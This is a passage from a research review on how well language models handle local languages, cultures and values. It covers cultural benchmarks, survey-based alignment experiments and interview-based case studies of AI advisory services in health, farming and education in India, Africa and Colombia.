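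GPT-5 mini ranked first, but it also played the user and marked the answers, so its ranking needs some independent support. Tan and colleagues had 42 people from the relevant places rate 1,250 conversations. GPT-5 mini's marks were within one point of the raters' consensus 90 percent of the time, slightly more often than the raters were within one point of each other. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale where most marks are near 4. The raters also saw only training conversations, in which the assistant had access to the hidden guidance, so they probably saw fewer bad answers than the test produced. Tan and colleagues do not treat the judge as a substitute for experts. They want local expert review and continuous community feedback wherever people use such a model, but their experiment did not test whether these would improve the advice.

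### Whether better models are closing the gap

| Test | Coverage | Size | Local people involved | Highest and lowest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended BLEnD, Ousidhoum and colleagues | 33 combinations of language and place | 15,000 short-answer questions in the original version | At least 5 per combination | GPT-4.1, short answers: 85% for Singapore in English, 31% for Morocco in Arabic |
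| *Global PIQA*, local part | 136 language varieties | 100 questions each | More than 350 researchers | Best models average over 90%; the best score in Burushaski is 59% |
| MSQA, Chen and colleagues | 11 languages | 1,064 questions | Native speakers wrote and checked every question | Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.7, MiniMax-M2.5 26.2 |
| IndQA, OpenAI | 12 languages of India | 2,278 questions | 261 experts | GPT-5 below 40% (November 2025) |
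| CultureConverse, Tan and colleagues | 10 countries | 14,610 conversations per model | 42 raters, who checked the marking | GPT-5 mini 4.28 out of 5, Mistral Small 3.25 |

Because the questions in the table differ between languages, comparing successive models on the same questions is a better way to measure how far the gap between them has narrowed. OpenAI's score on MSQA rose from 45.4 with GPT-5.2 to 55.6 with GPT-5.5. Its English score rose from 51 to 59 and its average over the test's six Asian languages rose from 38 to 52, so the gap shrank from about 13 points to 7. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain this, because Chen and colleagues published the questions after both models were released.

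This is the clearest support in these tests for the view that better general models will close the gap on their own. But it comes from one company's models, and the six languages (Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Thai) all have a lot of digital text. MSQA has no questions in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49.0 on MSQA, down from 52.8 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It declined to answer 39 percent of the time, up from 18 percent, but the share of wrong answers fell from 34 to 22 percent. For a service that advises patients or farmers, this change could well be an improvement despite the lower score.

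*Global PIQA* covers far more languages and tests models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 124 of the 136 language varieties, at least one model got 90 percent or more of the local questions right. The exceptions are mostly small languages, but they include Sundanese, which tens of millions of Indonesians speak. The best score was 70 percent in Sundanese and 59 percent in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan. With 100 questions and two options each, 59 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

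The gap also depends on which model a service can use. Gemma 4 31B was the best of the tested models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. It averaged 88 percent on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5 percent in sub-Saharan African languages. An organization that must keep patients' data on its own computers might have to rely on such a model.

The BLEnD results are less encouraging. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 percent on the new short-answer questions. The highest-ranked team in the competition used the newer GPT-5.2 with documents retrieved for each region and got the same average. Strict marking may limit how high any model can score, but it does not fully explain the differences between places. GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent in French and 67 percent in English on questions about France, but 31 percent in Arabic and 43 percent in English on questions about Morocco.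 So using the local language helped where there is plenty of text and hurt where there is less, although varied spelling in Moroccan Arabic may have lowered the Arabic score.

On the whole, the gap has almost disappeared on translated exams and is narrowing on local questions in languages with a lot of text. For the smallest languages, these tests have only one set of scores, so there is nothing earlier to compare them with.

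### Who writes the questions, and when

The people who set a test decide what counts as local knowledge, and they tend to be people researchers can easily reach. BLEnD found its Japanese, French and Australian participants through Prolific, a website for recruiting survey participants. Few speakers of smaller languages use Prolific, so BLEnD recruited them directly. *Global PIQA* drew its writers mostly from language technology researchers. OpenAI's Indian experts include a Telugu actor with over 750 films and a chess grandmaster. These experts know their subjects but may not know everyday details such as what children in a village school eat for lunch.

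Five people also cannot represent a country. Most of BLEnD's questions are about a country as a whole, although food and dialect vary even within Karnataka. A model could give the most common Indian answer every time and still be wrong for most of the districts where teachers use it.

Published questions can also end up in training data. The original BLEnD has been public since 2024, and some teams in the competition got perfect scores on its questions about China and near-perfect scores on those about Algeria. No team got more than 52 percent on the newly written questions about Morocco, Algeria's neighbor. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that the developers of Gemini and GPT-5 had trained on the old questions. BLEnD is therefore poor evidence that the work has to continue, because a leak can produce this gap between old and new questions without anyone trying to adapt a model.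 The same gap would also appear if adaptation only helps with what it covers.

Answers also go out of date. Fashions in school snacks change, and a model that gives the current favourite would be marked wrong if the answer key were old. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only facts that were settled by the end of 2023 and should not change afterwards. That keeps the answers valid, but it excludes facts about this season's pests and this year's curriculum. The argument for continuing work with local communities rests largely on such current knowledge, so even a perfect score on MSQA would not weaken it.

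Automatic marking adds another source of error, which may be worst where local expertise is scarce. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people graded 1,415 open-ended answers from eight models for accuracy, depth, grammar and fit to the situation. The automatic judge rated accuracy and depth significantly higher than native experts did. A judge with little knowledge of the culture may reward a detailed answer even when it is wrong. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, had knowledge scores five times those of the runner-up.

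### Tests for schools and services

Few of these tests resemble the work that a particular service does. The ones that use real exams, such as INCLUDE, come closest to a school curriculum, but they show only whether a model could pass them as a student. A model that can name the vitamins in spinach may still write a lesson around a vegetable that the local market never sells.

Some organizations are building tests that are closer to local needs. EdTech Hub's *How might low- and middle-income countries ensure embedded AI tech allows for alignment* describes one from Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence that measures how well models represent what Latin Americans know. Mainstream models easily identified Buenos Aires but failed to recognize common regional foods and important local figures. The article also mentions Common Sense, which asks in its risk assessments which people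 a product's developers did not consult before making assumptions about their experiences and values. Developers sometimes write tests for their own services too, as those of FarmerChat, a chatbot for farmers, did for speech recognition.

A test for Shiksha Copilot could borrow IndQA's method. Teachers from each part of Karnataka would write typical lesson requests and list what a usable plan must contain, including foods their students know and the format their supervisors require. The test would then cover institutional requirements, which the published tests miss. The teachers would have to revise the list whenever the curriculum or the format changed, so the school system would need some continuing local work even to check whether its lesson planner still produces usable plans.

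## Experiments with one-time adaptation

Experiments on values provide the best support for the view that one good adaptation is enough. Researchers ask a model survey questions, change its instructions or train it further, and measure how much closer its answers come to those of people in a particular country. Adding a single sentence to the instructions sometimes halves the difference.

### Placing a model on a map of values

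The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust and family. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten such questions to map the world's cultures on two axes. One runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and national pride, to secular ones.

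Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on this map. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with five models that anyone can download. They ask a model the ten questions, for instance how happy it would say it is on a scale from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy), and tell it to reply only with a number. From each answer they subtract the average human answer, then divide by the standard deviation. They multiply the ten results by fixed weights and add them up, once for each axis, which gives the model a point on the map. Cultural distance is the straight line from that point to a country's point:

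d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

In an example with invented numbers, people's answers to the happiness question average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so a model that answers 1 gets (1 − 2.0) / 0.8 = −1.25 on that question. The answers to all ten questions together place the model at (1.4, 0.8) and an imaginary country at (−1.0, −1.0), so the distance between them is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0. The researchers then tell the model that it is a citizen of that country. Its new answers place it at (−0.1, 0.2), which halves the distance to √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5.

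Other researchers use a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared national cultures. Its 24 questions yield scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the differences between their six scores. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, call alignment strong if the total is below 90, an average of less than 15 points per dimension, and soft if it is between 90 and 120.

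### What models answer by default

When the prompt named no country, the GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Eren and colleagues found that their five models, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, clustered on the self-expression side. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models, including four Chinese ones and one built for Arabic, and every model they could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map. That half includes many countries, though, and two small Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored too secular to fit on the chart, so "Western" describes the models' general lean better than it describes each model.

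Luther and Brown tested eight models on Hofstede's questionnaire and compared the results with six countries. Five of the models came closest to the United States. The closest was DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, with a total distance of 52. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, which is surprising given their training data.

In a companion study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) looked more closely at the Chinese models. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They gave six models the questionnaire in English and in Chinese. In each language, they ran it with no country named, with the United States named and with China named. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions. The country where a company is based is evidently a poor guide to the values its model expresses.

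### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means instructing a model to answer as a person from a named country would. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), in Tao and colleagues' experiment it brought the later GPT models' answers closer to those of people in 71 to 81 percent of countries, but did not help for the rest.

Eren and colleagues used the sentence "You are a citizen of", followed by the country's name. They also had a program called DSPy write the instruction. It uses a second model to propose rewordings, tries them on a set of countries, and keeps the one that brings the answers closest to the surveys. They then measured the distance between the answers and the surveys for countries the program had not used. The table gives the average distance under each condition, using the most successful version of the program, with a large model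 proposing the rewordings.

| Model | No country named | Handwritten instruction | Instruction written by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The handwritten sentence cut the average distance by 29 to 56 percent. The software's instructions did better for four of the five models, but when a very small model proposed the rewordings, they kept a clear advantage only on Llama 4. The software tuned and tested its instructions on the same ten questions. Holding back some countries shows that an instruction works for countries it was not tuned on, but the instruction might have no effect on other questions.

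Adaptation can improve alignment most for the countries furthest from a model's default. With the software's instruction, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.3 units closer to Jordan but only 0.1 closer to the United States.

Results from Hofstede's questionnaire are more mixed. In Luther and Brown's tests, naming the country reduced the eight models' combined distance by 22 percent for India, 19 percent for Japan and 17 percent for China, but increased it by 4 percent for Iran and 14 percent for France. No model reached a strong alignment with China, and Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six countries. When told to answer as French people, all eight models came out closer to the United States than to France. France is rich, Western and well supplied with text, so a shortage of data cannot be the only reason prompting fails.

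### Which wording works

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared ways of adapting a model's answers to a country. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four newer models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They scored, from 0 to 100, the gap between a model's answer and the distribution of people's answers. When they asked in English and named no country, the average gap was 31 to 37 points, depending on the model. The table shows how many points each change reduced the gap by. A minus sign means the gap grew.

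| Model | Question in the local language | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −3.4 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Asking the model to predict local opinion worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country wordings. Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks because the model gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction questions. Ordinary users are most likely to mention where they are from, but that helped little. A developer who wants a model to take local opinion into account would do better to have it predict that opinion first.

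These gains look small partly because no single answer can match a divided population. If half the people say yes and half say no, either answer is off by 50 points. GPT-5.4's drop from 34 points to 27 may therefore be a larger share of the possible improvement than it appears.

The models improved most on religion and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India, China and Kenya, which differ from the English-speaking countries in several well-known ways. The models did badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust theirs and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than fine distinctions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found something similar on Hofstede's dimensions, where the models placed all the countries close together near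 the middle of the scales.

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, naming China in the questions brought the six models' survey answers closer to China's than asking in Chinese did. When the questions named no country, the models' average distance from China was 225 in English and 191 in Chinese. When the questions named China, it was 158 in English and 177 in Chinese. For survey answers, then, developers can get most of the available benefit without translation.

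*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated a friend's depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. Neither answer is necessarily better, but a bilingual user could get different health advice by switching languages, probably without knowing it.

### Training on cultural data

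Further training should be able to do more than a sentence in a prompt, but the experiments so far show only modest gains.

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, compared prompting and training on the same model, using 261 questions from the World Values Survey and 18 countries. For each country, the model read the majority's answers to 65 questions and wrote out the norms that seemed to lie behind them. The researchers then either put those norms into the prompt or trained the model to reason with them, and tested it on the remaining questions. Their largest model scored 65.6 out of 100 before any change, 68.2 with the norms in the prompt and 66.9 after training. On CDEval, a separate test based on Hofstede's dimensions, the trained model scored 60.5 across four countries, 0.7 points better than a version trained on the survey answers alone, so the benefit of adding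 norms carried over to a different test but was very small.

A higher score is also not always better for a service. In one example, the model had to answer, as an American, whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. Before training it answered no, giving compassion as the reason. After training on the norms it answered yes, and its score improved because most Americans give that answer. A model therefore scores higher on survey alignment when it reproduces the majority's view of unpopular groups. People in the same town could reasonably disagree about whether a health service should reproduce that view.

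Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *AlignCultura*, tested two models with cultural training, CultureLLM and CulturePark, on 1,500 English prompts about culture. Automated judges marked the answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the researchers combined these marks into a single score. A perfect model would score about 67. CulturePark scored 49.1 and CultureLLM 48.1, while two small models without cultural training, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model, scored 43.5 and 44.5. CulturePark made at least one cultural mistake, such as a stereotype, in 36 percent of its answers, compared with 55 percent for Qwen3-8B.

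So cultural training probably helped on this test. But Claude 3 Opus, a general model from 2024, scored 50.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched CulturePark's 49.1. A team that can afford a strong general model may therefore gain nothing from a small, culturally trained one. This is consistent with the view that better general models will close the gap.

The test is narrow. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers, 771 of the 1,500 prompts fall into two overlapping categories for festivals, and no members of the cultures covered marked the answers. Kashyap and colleagues did not try the models on any other test, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold elsewhere.

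Developers could instead ask local people which of two answers they prefer and train on their choices. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons people give for such choices in conversations about values and controversial subjects, in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They found that 11 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 56 percent mentioned helpfulness. A model trained on these choices would mostly learn to be more helpful. To teach it values, a team would have to ask people about them directly.

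### Models built for a region

Several organizations have built models around a particular language. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three of these models with the four general models. When predicting people's answers, Airavata, a Hindi model, reduced the gap for India by 3.1 points, compared with 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.3 for GPT-5.4 and 10.8 for Gemini. Jais, an Arabic model, moved 2.2 points away from respondents in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the general models moved 3.6 to 12.1 points closer. The Russian company Yandex's model did slightly better than GPT-5.4 at answering as a Russian, but far worse at predicting Russians' answers.

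These models are small (Jais and Yandex's have about 8 billion parameters each), so the comparison shows only what a service would get by choosing one model over another, not what local data contributes. A fairer experiment would take one model, at a size that services use, and test it before and after training on local text.

Nguyen and Ahmad provide a little more evidence from AceGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on Arabic text. It refused to answer the question about national pride, so they could not place the model on the map. When they filled in a neutral answer as a rough check, the nearest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Arab country was nearby. However, they asked all their questions in English, which may have put an Arabic model at a disadvantage.

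Regional models can still be useful, because developers may choose them mainly for their language skills, their cost or the control they offer. For example, Shiksha Copilot uses Sarvam 2B to translate lessons into Kannada, and the model's opinions hardly matter for that task.

### Whether the scores are stable

These survey methods assume that a model has fairly stable values, that a model which agrees with a culture on some issues will agree with it on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a culture's point of view. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested all three assumptions. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, the five leading models in that study showed failures on all three.

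Nguyen and Ahmad then measured the instability. They asked each question in 30 wordings, some neutral, some friendly and some combative, and also repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation by chance + variation with wording) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent). Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, more than the average benefit of 0.8 to 1.4 units from naming a country in Eren and colleagues' experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. Some models were much steadier, and one small Qwen model barely moved.

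The 42 percent figure compares noise with the differences between models. If all the models sat at almost the same point, far from Jordan, the ratio would be huge even though their distance from Jordan was clear. The figure is therefore a good reason to distrust rankings of models, but a weaker reason to doubt the lean they share. Nguyen and Ahmad reproduced that lean, and their models' average position was within 0.4 units of the position Tao and colleagues found for GPT models.

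Researchers can also reduce the noise. Eren and colleagues did this by averaging over several prompt wordings and using the same wordings with and without a named country. When the average distance to a large number of countries falls by a third or more under those conditions, the improvement is probably real. But a claim that one model is 0.3 units closer to Kenya than another model deserves little weight.

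Refusals are harder to fix. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every wording, and these are among the topics on which countries differ most. As developers train models not to give opinions on such subjects, these surveys may become less usable.

### Whether a country is a culture

Cultural prompting treats a country as if it had a single culture. Communications of the ACM's *Global AI Cultures* cites the critic Raymond Williams's point that cultures also vary between social and economic groups within a nation, and warns against cultural essentialism, which reduces a culture to a stereotype. The experts on Shiksha Copilot faced this problem in practice when they divided Karnataka into three regions.

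Yao and colleagues measured how much a national average leaves out by surveying more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their values. Groups within a country, such as age or ethnic groups, differed from each other by 0.31 points on average, and the countries differed by 0.35. We therefore learn only slightly more about someone's values from their country than from their group within it.

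The country still matters, since a small random sample of a country's own people represented it better than a full sample from one of the other countries. Naming the country also improved the match between the models' simulated respondents and the real ones. But the simulated respondents were too alike. They resembled adults under 45 more than older ones, and in Singapore they resembled Chinese, Malay and Indian residents more than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Adding personal details to the prompt did not remove these differences.

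The simulations were also closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they themselves valued. Models seem to have learned a society's public image of itself, which may well be more conservative or uniform than its members are. A developer could describe a more specific person, such as a young mother in coastal Karnataka, but national surveys rarely include enough such people to check the result.

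Another finding from Yao and colleagues weakens the whole method because it concerns people, not models. They tested whether a person's answers to a values questionnaire predict which values that person puts first in a concrete situation. Given two values, the questionnaire picked the one the person ranked higher about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Software converted the answers about situations into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes probably lowered the figure. Still, people's priorities clearly depended on the subject. They put conformity ahead of independence in questions about law and rights, but well behind it in personal life choices. A model could match a country's survey answers perfectly and still give advice that most people there would reject.

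### "Thick" outputs

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, think that scores of this kind miss what culture is. They draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, and that only someone who knows the people and the situation can tell which one means something. Geertz called an account that includes such meaning a "thick description". Orlowski and colleagues want AI systems to produce "thick outputs", which reflect the respect, hierarchy and relationships implied in an exchange as well as the facts.

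They set three conditions for this. The model must have an adequate picture of a particular cultural setting, limited to what people will use the model for. It must be able to produce answers with several layers of meaning. Each answer must also respond to the intentions and cultural cues in the user's message. A model therefore cannot be culturally aligned in general, since the same answer may suit one conversation and not another. They recommend getting feedback from varied groups of users, observing how people use a system in real life, and testing it repeatedly.

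Yao and colleagues give the example of two participants, one in Singapore and one in China, who both thought that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant cared mainly about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. A survey would record the same answer for both. A model that explained the policy to one participant using the other's reasons would match that participant's opinion but might still sound foreign.

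How to apply the proposal is less clear. Orlowski and colleagues report no experiment and give no rule for deciding whether an answer is thick enough, so two anthropologists might disagree. Observing users is also too slow to help a team with a dozen languages choose between two models this week. Surveys can help with that choice, though crudely. Tests in which local experts list what a good answer should contain, such as OpenAI's IndQA, are a workable compromise, although they still fix the criteria in advance.

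The proposal also supports both sides of the argument over one-time adaptation. Science lessons for schools in Karnataka are the kind of limited setting that Orlowski and colleagues recommend, and a careful team might learn most of what matters about it before launch. But if a good fit depends on each exchange, no test before launch can guarantee it, and someone who understands the setting would have to keep reading real conversations.

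### When the model or the country changes

If adapting a model once is enough, its cultural alignment scores should rise after the adaptation and stay up. Cultural prompting raises scores for most models and most countries, and it takes almost no effort. Developers who serve users outside the West miss this improvement if they don't at least name the country in the prompt.

None of these studies adapted a model and returned to it a year later, so they don't show directly whether the improvement lasts. Tests of the same instruction on successive models provide some indirect evidence. In Eren and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 given the handwritten sentence was an average distance of 1.0 from the countries it was imitating, while its successor, Llama 4, was at 2.0. With Luther and Brown's prompts, GPT-4 came closer to the six countries overall than the newer GPT-5 did. A team that upgrades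 its model therefore cannot assume that an old instruction will work as well as before. However, an engineer with the survey data could find and fix the problem, so this is an argument for maintenance but not yet for a standing local team.

The countries change too. Eren and colleagues compared their models with surveys from 2005 to 2022, and Wedgwood and colleagues used answers from 2017 to 2022, so a perfect score would mean that a model matches the recent past. This is probably tolerable for values, which tend to shift over decades. A single adaptation may last longer for values than for any other part of local life. The surveys don't cover faster-changing matters such as the curriculum.

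None of the experiments included a group of local people who kept correcting the model after the first adaptation. They can therefore show that adapting a model is better than leaving it alone, but not that further work would add nothing. They also measured only the model's answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions, so a school or clinic would still have to find out whether a model that scores better is more useful to the people it serves.

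## Case studies of AI services in daily use

Some problems appear only after a service opens to the public, so benchmarks and survey experiments miss them. To learn about these problems, Dennison and colleagues interviewed 17 people who build or run eight AI services in India, Bangladesh, Colombia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Ghana. Together, the services cover education, health, farming and law in 18 languages. All eight have real users, are free to use and run under non-profit organizations.

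The interviews took place in June and July 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. Ten interviewees were AI developers, and seven were domain experts, practitioners who told the developers what users needed and watched how the service worked in practice. The researchers also read papers and documentation about the services, and sent each team a seven- to nine-page summary to correct.

| Service | What it does | Use | Countries | Launch |
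|---|---|---|---|---|
| VetBot | Advises farmers on sick animals | Fewer than 500 users | India | 2025 |
| FarmerChat | Gives farming advice | About 15,000 farmers | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria | 2023 |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' health questions by text message | About 350,000 women | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria | 2023 |
| CataractBot | Answers cataract patients and their families | About 2,000 patients | India | 2024 |
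| ASHABot | Answers community health workers | About 5,000 health workers | India | 2024 |
| ReadAI | Assesses children reading aloud | About 5,000 children | Colombia, India | 2025 |
| Shiksha Copilot | Drafts lesson plans | About 1,100 teachers | India | 2024 |
| LegalTranslateAI | Translates court documents | About 120,000 judgments | Bangladesh, India | 2019 |

ReadAI and LegalTranslateAI are pseudonyms that the interviewees asked for.

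Dennison and colleagues sorted what they heard into six factors that shaped the services: language, institution, safety, task, end-user demography and domain. Language, institution and domain roughly match the layers of language, rules and knowledge in the Shiksha Copilot lesson on nutrients. Safety includes measures such as having a doctor check an answer. Task means the demands of a particular job. For example, ordinary speech recognition corrects a speaker's mistakes, while a reading test has to preserve them. Demography covers differences such as age, gender and income. PROMPTS uses text messages so that mothers with basic phones can afford it, and women who use FarmerChat tend to describe machinery in less technical words than men.

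Dennison and colleagues conclude that human labour did more than technical expertise alone to make the services safe and effective. They offer 12 guidelines, half of which concern whether the work has to continue. They advise developers and local experts to work as equal partners, and teams to treat language support, document updates and safety checks as running costs. They also advise trying instructions and glossaries before training a model, because many organizations cannot afford to maintain a trained one. They recommend making models easy to replace and releasing them to a small number of users first, because many failures appear only in real use. How well the interviews support this advice depends on why the work had to be repeated.

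### Words nobody had listed

Farmers in Tamil Nadu use several dialect words for fever, and VetBot failed to recognize some of them. The developers added the missing words to the model's instructions, but more kept turning up, so the team eventually dropped this approach and asked farmers to use "standard Tamil". The work was still needed, but a small project that relied on field volunteers could not keep doing it.

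VetBot also gave treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs. The Tamil word for lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for goat, *aadu*, so the search software fetched the wrong passages. The project's experts caught the mistake, but a developer who knew no Tamil would have seen a plausible answer about a sick animal.

FarmerChat had a similar problem in Bihar, where farmers often use Bhojpuri words in place of Hindi ones. Its developers worked with local people on a glossary that converts those words into Hindi before the question reaches the model. This was much easier than training a Bhojpuri model, and it worked because the farmers' speech was close to Hindi, which models handle well.

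Testing can catch some of these words before launch. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which field workers from Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit, asked 374 questions. The service is for India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), community health workers with a few weeks of initial training. The translation software sometimes turned the workers' own title into "hope", the Hindi meaning of *asha*. The speech software often transcribed Antara, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna". The team gave the model the original Hindi alongside the English translation and started a dictionary of misheard terms, initially with four entries.

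A glossary should need fewer additions each year as common words run out. Rare words and new products will keep appearing, but a model trained on more dialect will need fewer entries for them. Dennison and colleagues do not report a monthly count of new entries, which would show whether the work tapers off.

### Rules and facts with an expiry date

When the state of Rajasthan introduced the LADO scheme, which pays families who have a baby girl, patients asked health workers about it, and the health workers asked ASHABot. The bot could not answer because its documents did not cover the scheme. The project's experts noticed the gap through user feedback and conversation logs and added the missing information.

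ASHABot answers only from documents that its team has approved, which lowers the risk that a health worker passes on a rumour or a scheme from the wrong state. A current model with web search might well find a new scheme by itself, but as long as the team wants this protection, someone has to keep approving new documents. That person needs to know which offices issue the rules, though the task could take very little time.

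Rules also differ between regions. The government of Andhra Pradesh promotes natural farming and does not want to encourage chemicals, so FarmerChat uses only the state's own documents there. Its developers can set this up once per region and update it only when the policy changes. The arrangement may suit the government better than the farmer, since someone with a serious pest problem in Andhra Pradesh may never hear about a pesticide that the same service would suggest elsewhere.

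Farming advice goes out of date too. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to pesticides change within one to three years. New crop varieties and shifting rainfall also make old advice wrong. The researchers, who work for Digital Green, the organization behind FarmerChat, found that basic principles, such as the ratios in which crops need nutrients, carried over from one country to another, but that advice about rice pests in Bihar did not suit western Kenya.

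Their experiment measured what local expertise adds at a single point in time. Reviewers corrected AI answers to farmers' questions, and software split the corrected answers into separate facts, such as the amount of urea to apply to rice 21 days after transplanting. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 9,572 questions from Bihar and the matching facts, then tested it on 1,197 other questions. Training raised the share of the experts' facts included in its answers from 26 to 50 percent. The share of its statements that matched the experts' facts fell from 64 to 53 percent, because its answers now contained more statements. In a blind comparison of 308 pairs of answers, agronomists, who could not call a tie, preferred the trained model 66 percent of the time.

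The experts' corrections helped, but other results in the experiment are less favourable to expert labour. On a score that combines the two percentages, the trained model got 51.8 out of 100, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from 2024, got 48.2 without any training on these facts. Adding a moderate amount of AI-written and other mixed material to the training data lowered the small model's score to 33.0, below its starting score. With a much larger mixed set, it reached 52.7, slightly more than with the experts' corrections alone. A large enough set of cheaper material may therefore replace some of the experts' time.

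None of the models in the experiment can reflect a pesticide ban announced after its training. Singh and colleagues suggest training a model on stable principles and having it retrieve information that changes quickly from documents. Experts would then have to revisit only the documents, which is much less work than repeating the whole exercise.

### Recordings made in the wrong conditions

ReadAI listens to children read aloud in Hindi or Marathi and records their mistakes. Speech software designed for adults worked poorly on children's speech, so ReadAI's parent organization trained its own. Field staff and partner organizations helped it collect about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, or about 50 seconds per child. Trained annotators labelled the recordings with help from 2,900 volunteers, who worked through 33,000 samples in 475 hours. Each volunteer averaged only about ten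 minutes, so organizing so many people was probably harder than the labelling itself.

At first the team used noise-cancelling microphones to get clean recordings. The model then did poorly in the noisy places where reading assessments happen, so the team had to collect data again under ordinary conditions. Dennison and colleagues do not report how much of the 2,500 hours came from the second round.

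This is good evidence for trying a system in a few schools before recording thousands of children. It is weaker evidence for ongoing work, because the noise around a reading test does not change much from year to year. FarmerChat's team avoided the mistake by recording farmers where they would use the service. ReadAI does involve some ongoing work, however, because the field staff who run the assessments can overrule the software, and developers use the patterns in their corrections to improve it.

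### New languages at PROMPTS

PROMPTS receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. Software first predicts each message's topic and urgency. AI then answers the routine questions, about 80 percent of the total, while medical and urgent ones go to a help desk. If that share holds, the help desk staff handle roughly 2,400 messages a day.

To build the sorting software, people labelled about 100,000 messages that mothers had sent to the help desk in earlier years. Ready-made software had consistently failed because many mothers mix English with a local language in the same message. The labelling was a large but mostly one-time job, while the help desk needs staff permanently. PROMPTS uses incoming questions to update its models every six to twelve months.

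The team checked the model's replies more closely in a new language than in an established one. Replies in Swahili could go straight to the mother, but nobody yet knew how well the model wrote Hausa, so a help-desk worker reviewed every Hausa reply until feedback gave the developers enough confidence to stop. Medical questions in every language went to a person.

Dennison and colleagues do not give an error rate at which the developers decided to trust the Hausa model. A fixed threshold would be safer than a general feeling of confidence. Checking a small sample of replies indefinitely would also be safer, because replacing the model can bring back old mistakes.

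### Testing each new speech model

Most farmers would rather speak to FarmerChat than type, and a single misheard word can change the question. The software might turn *mushroom* into *masoor*, which means red lentils. Whenever a new speech model comes out, the developers test it on recordings that people have transcribed and compare the results.

The usual measure is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

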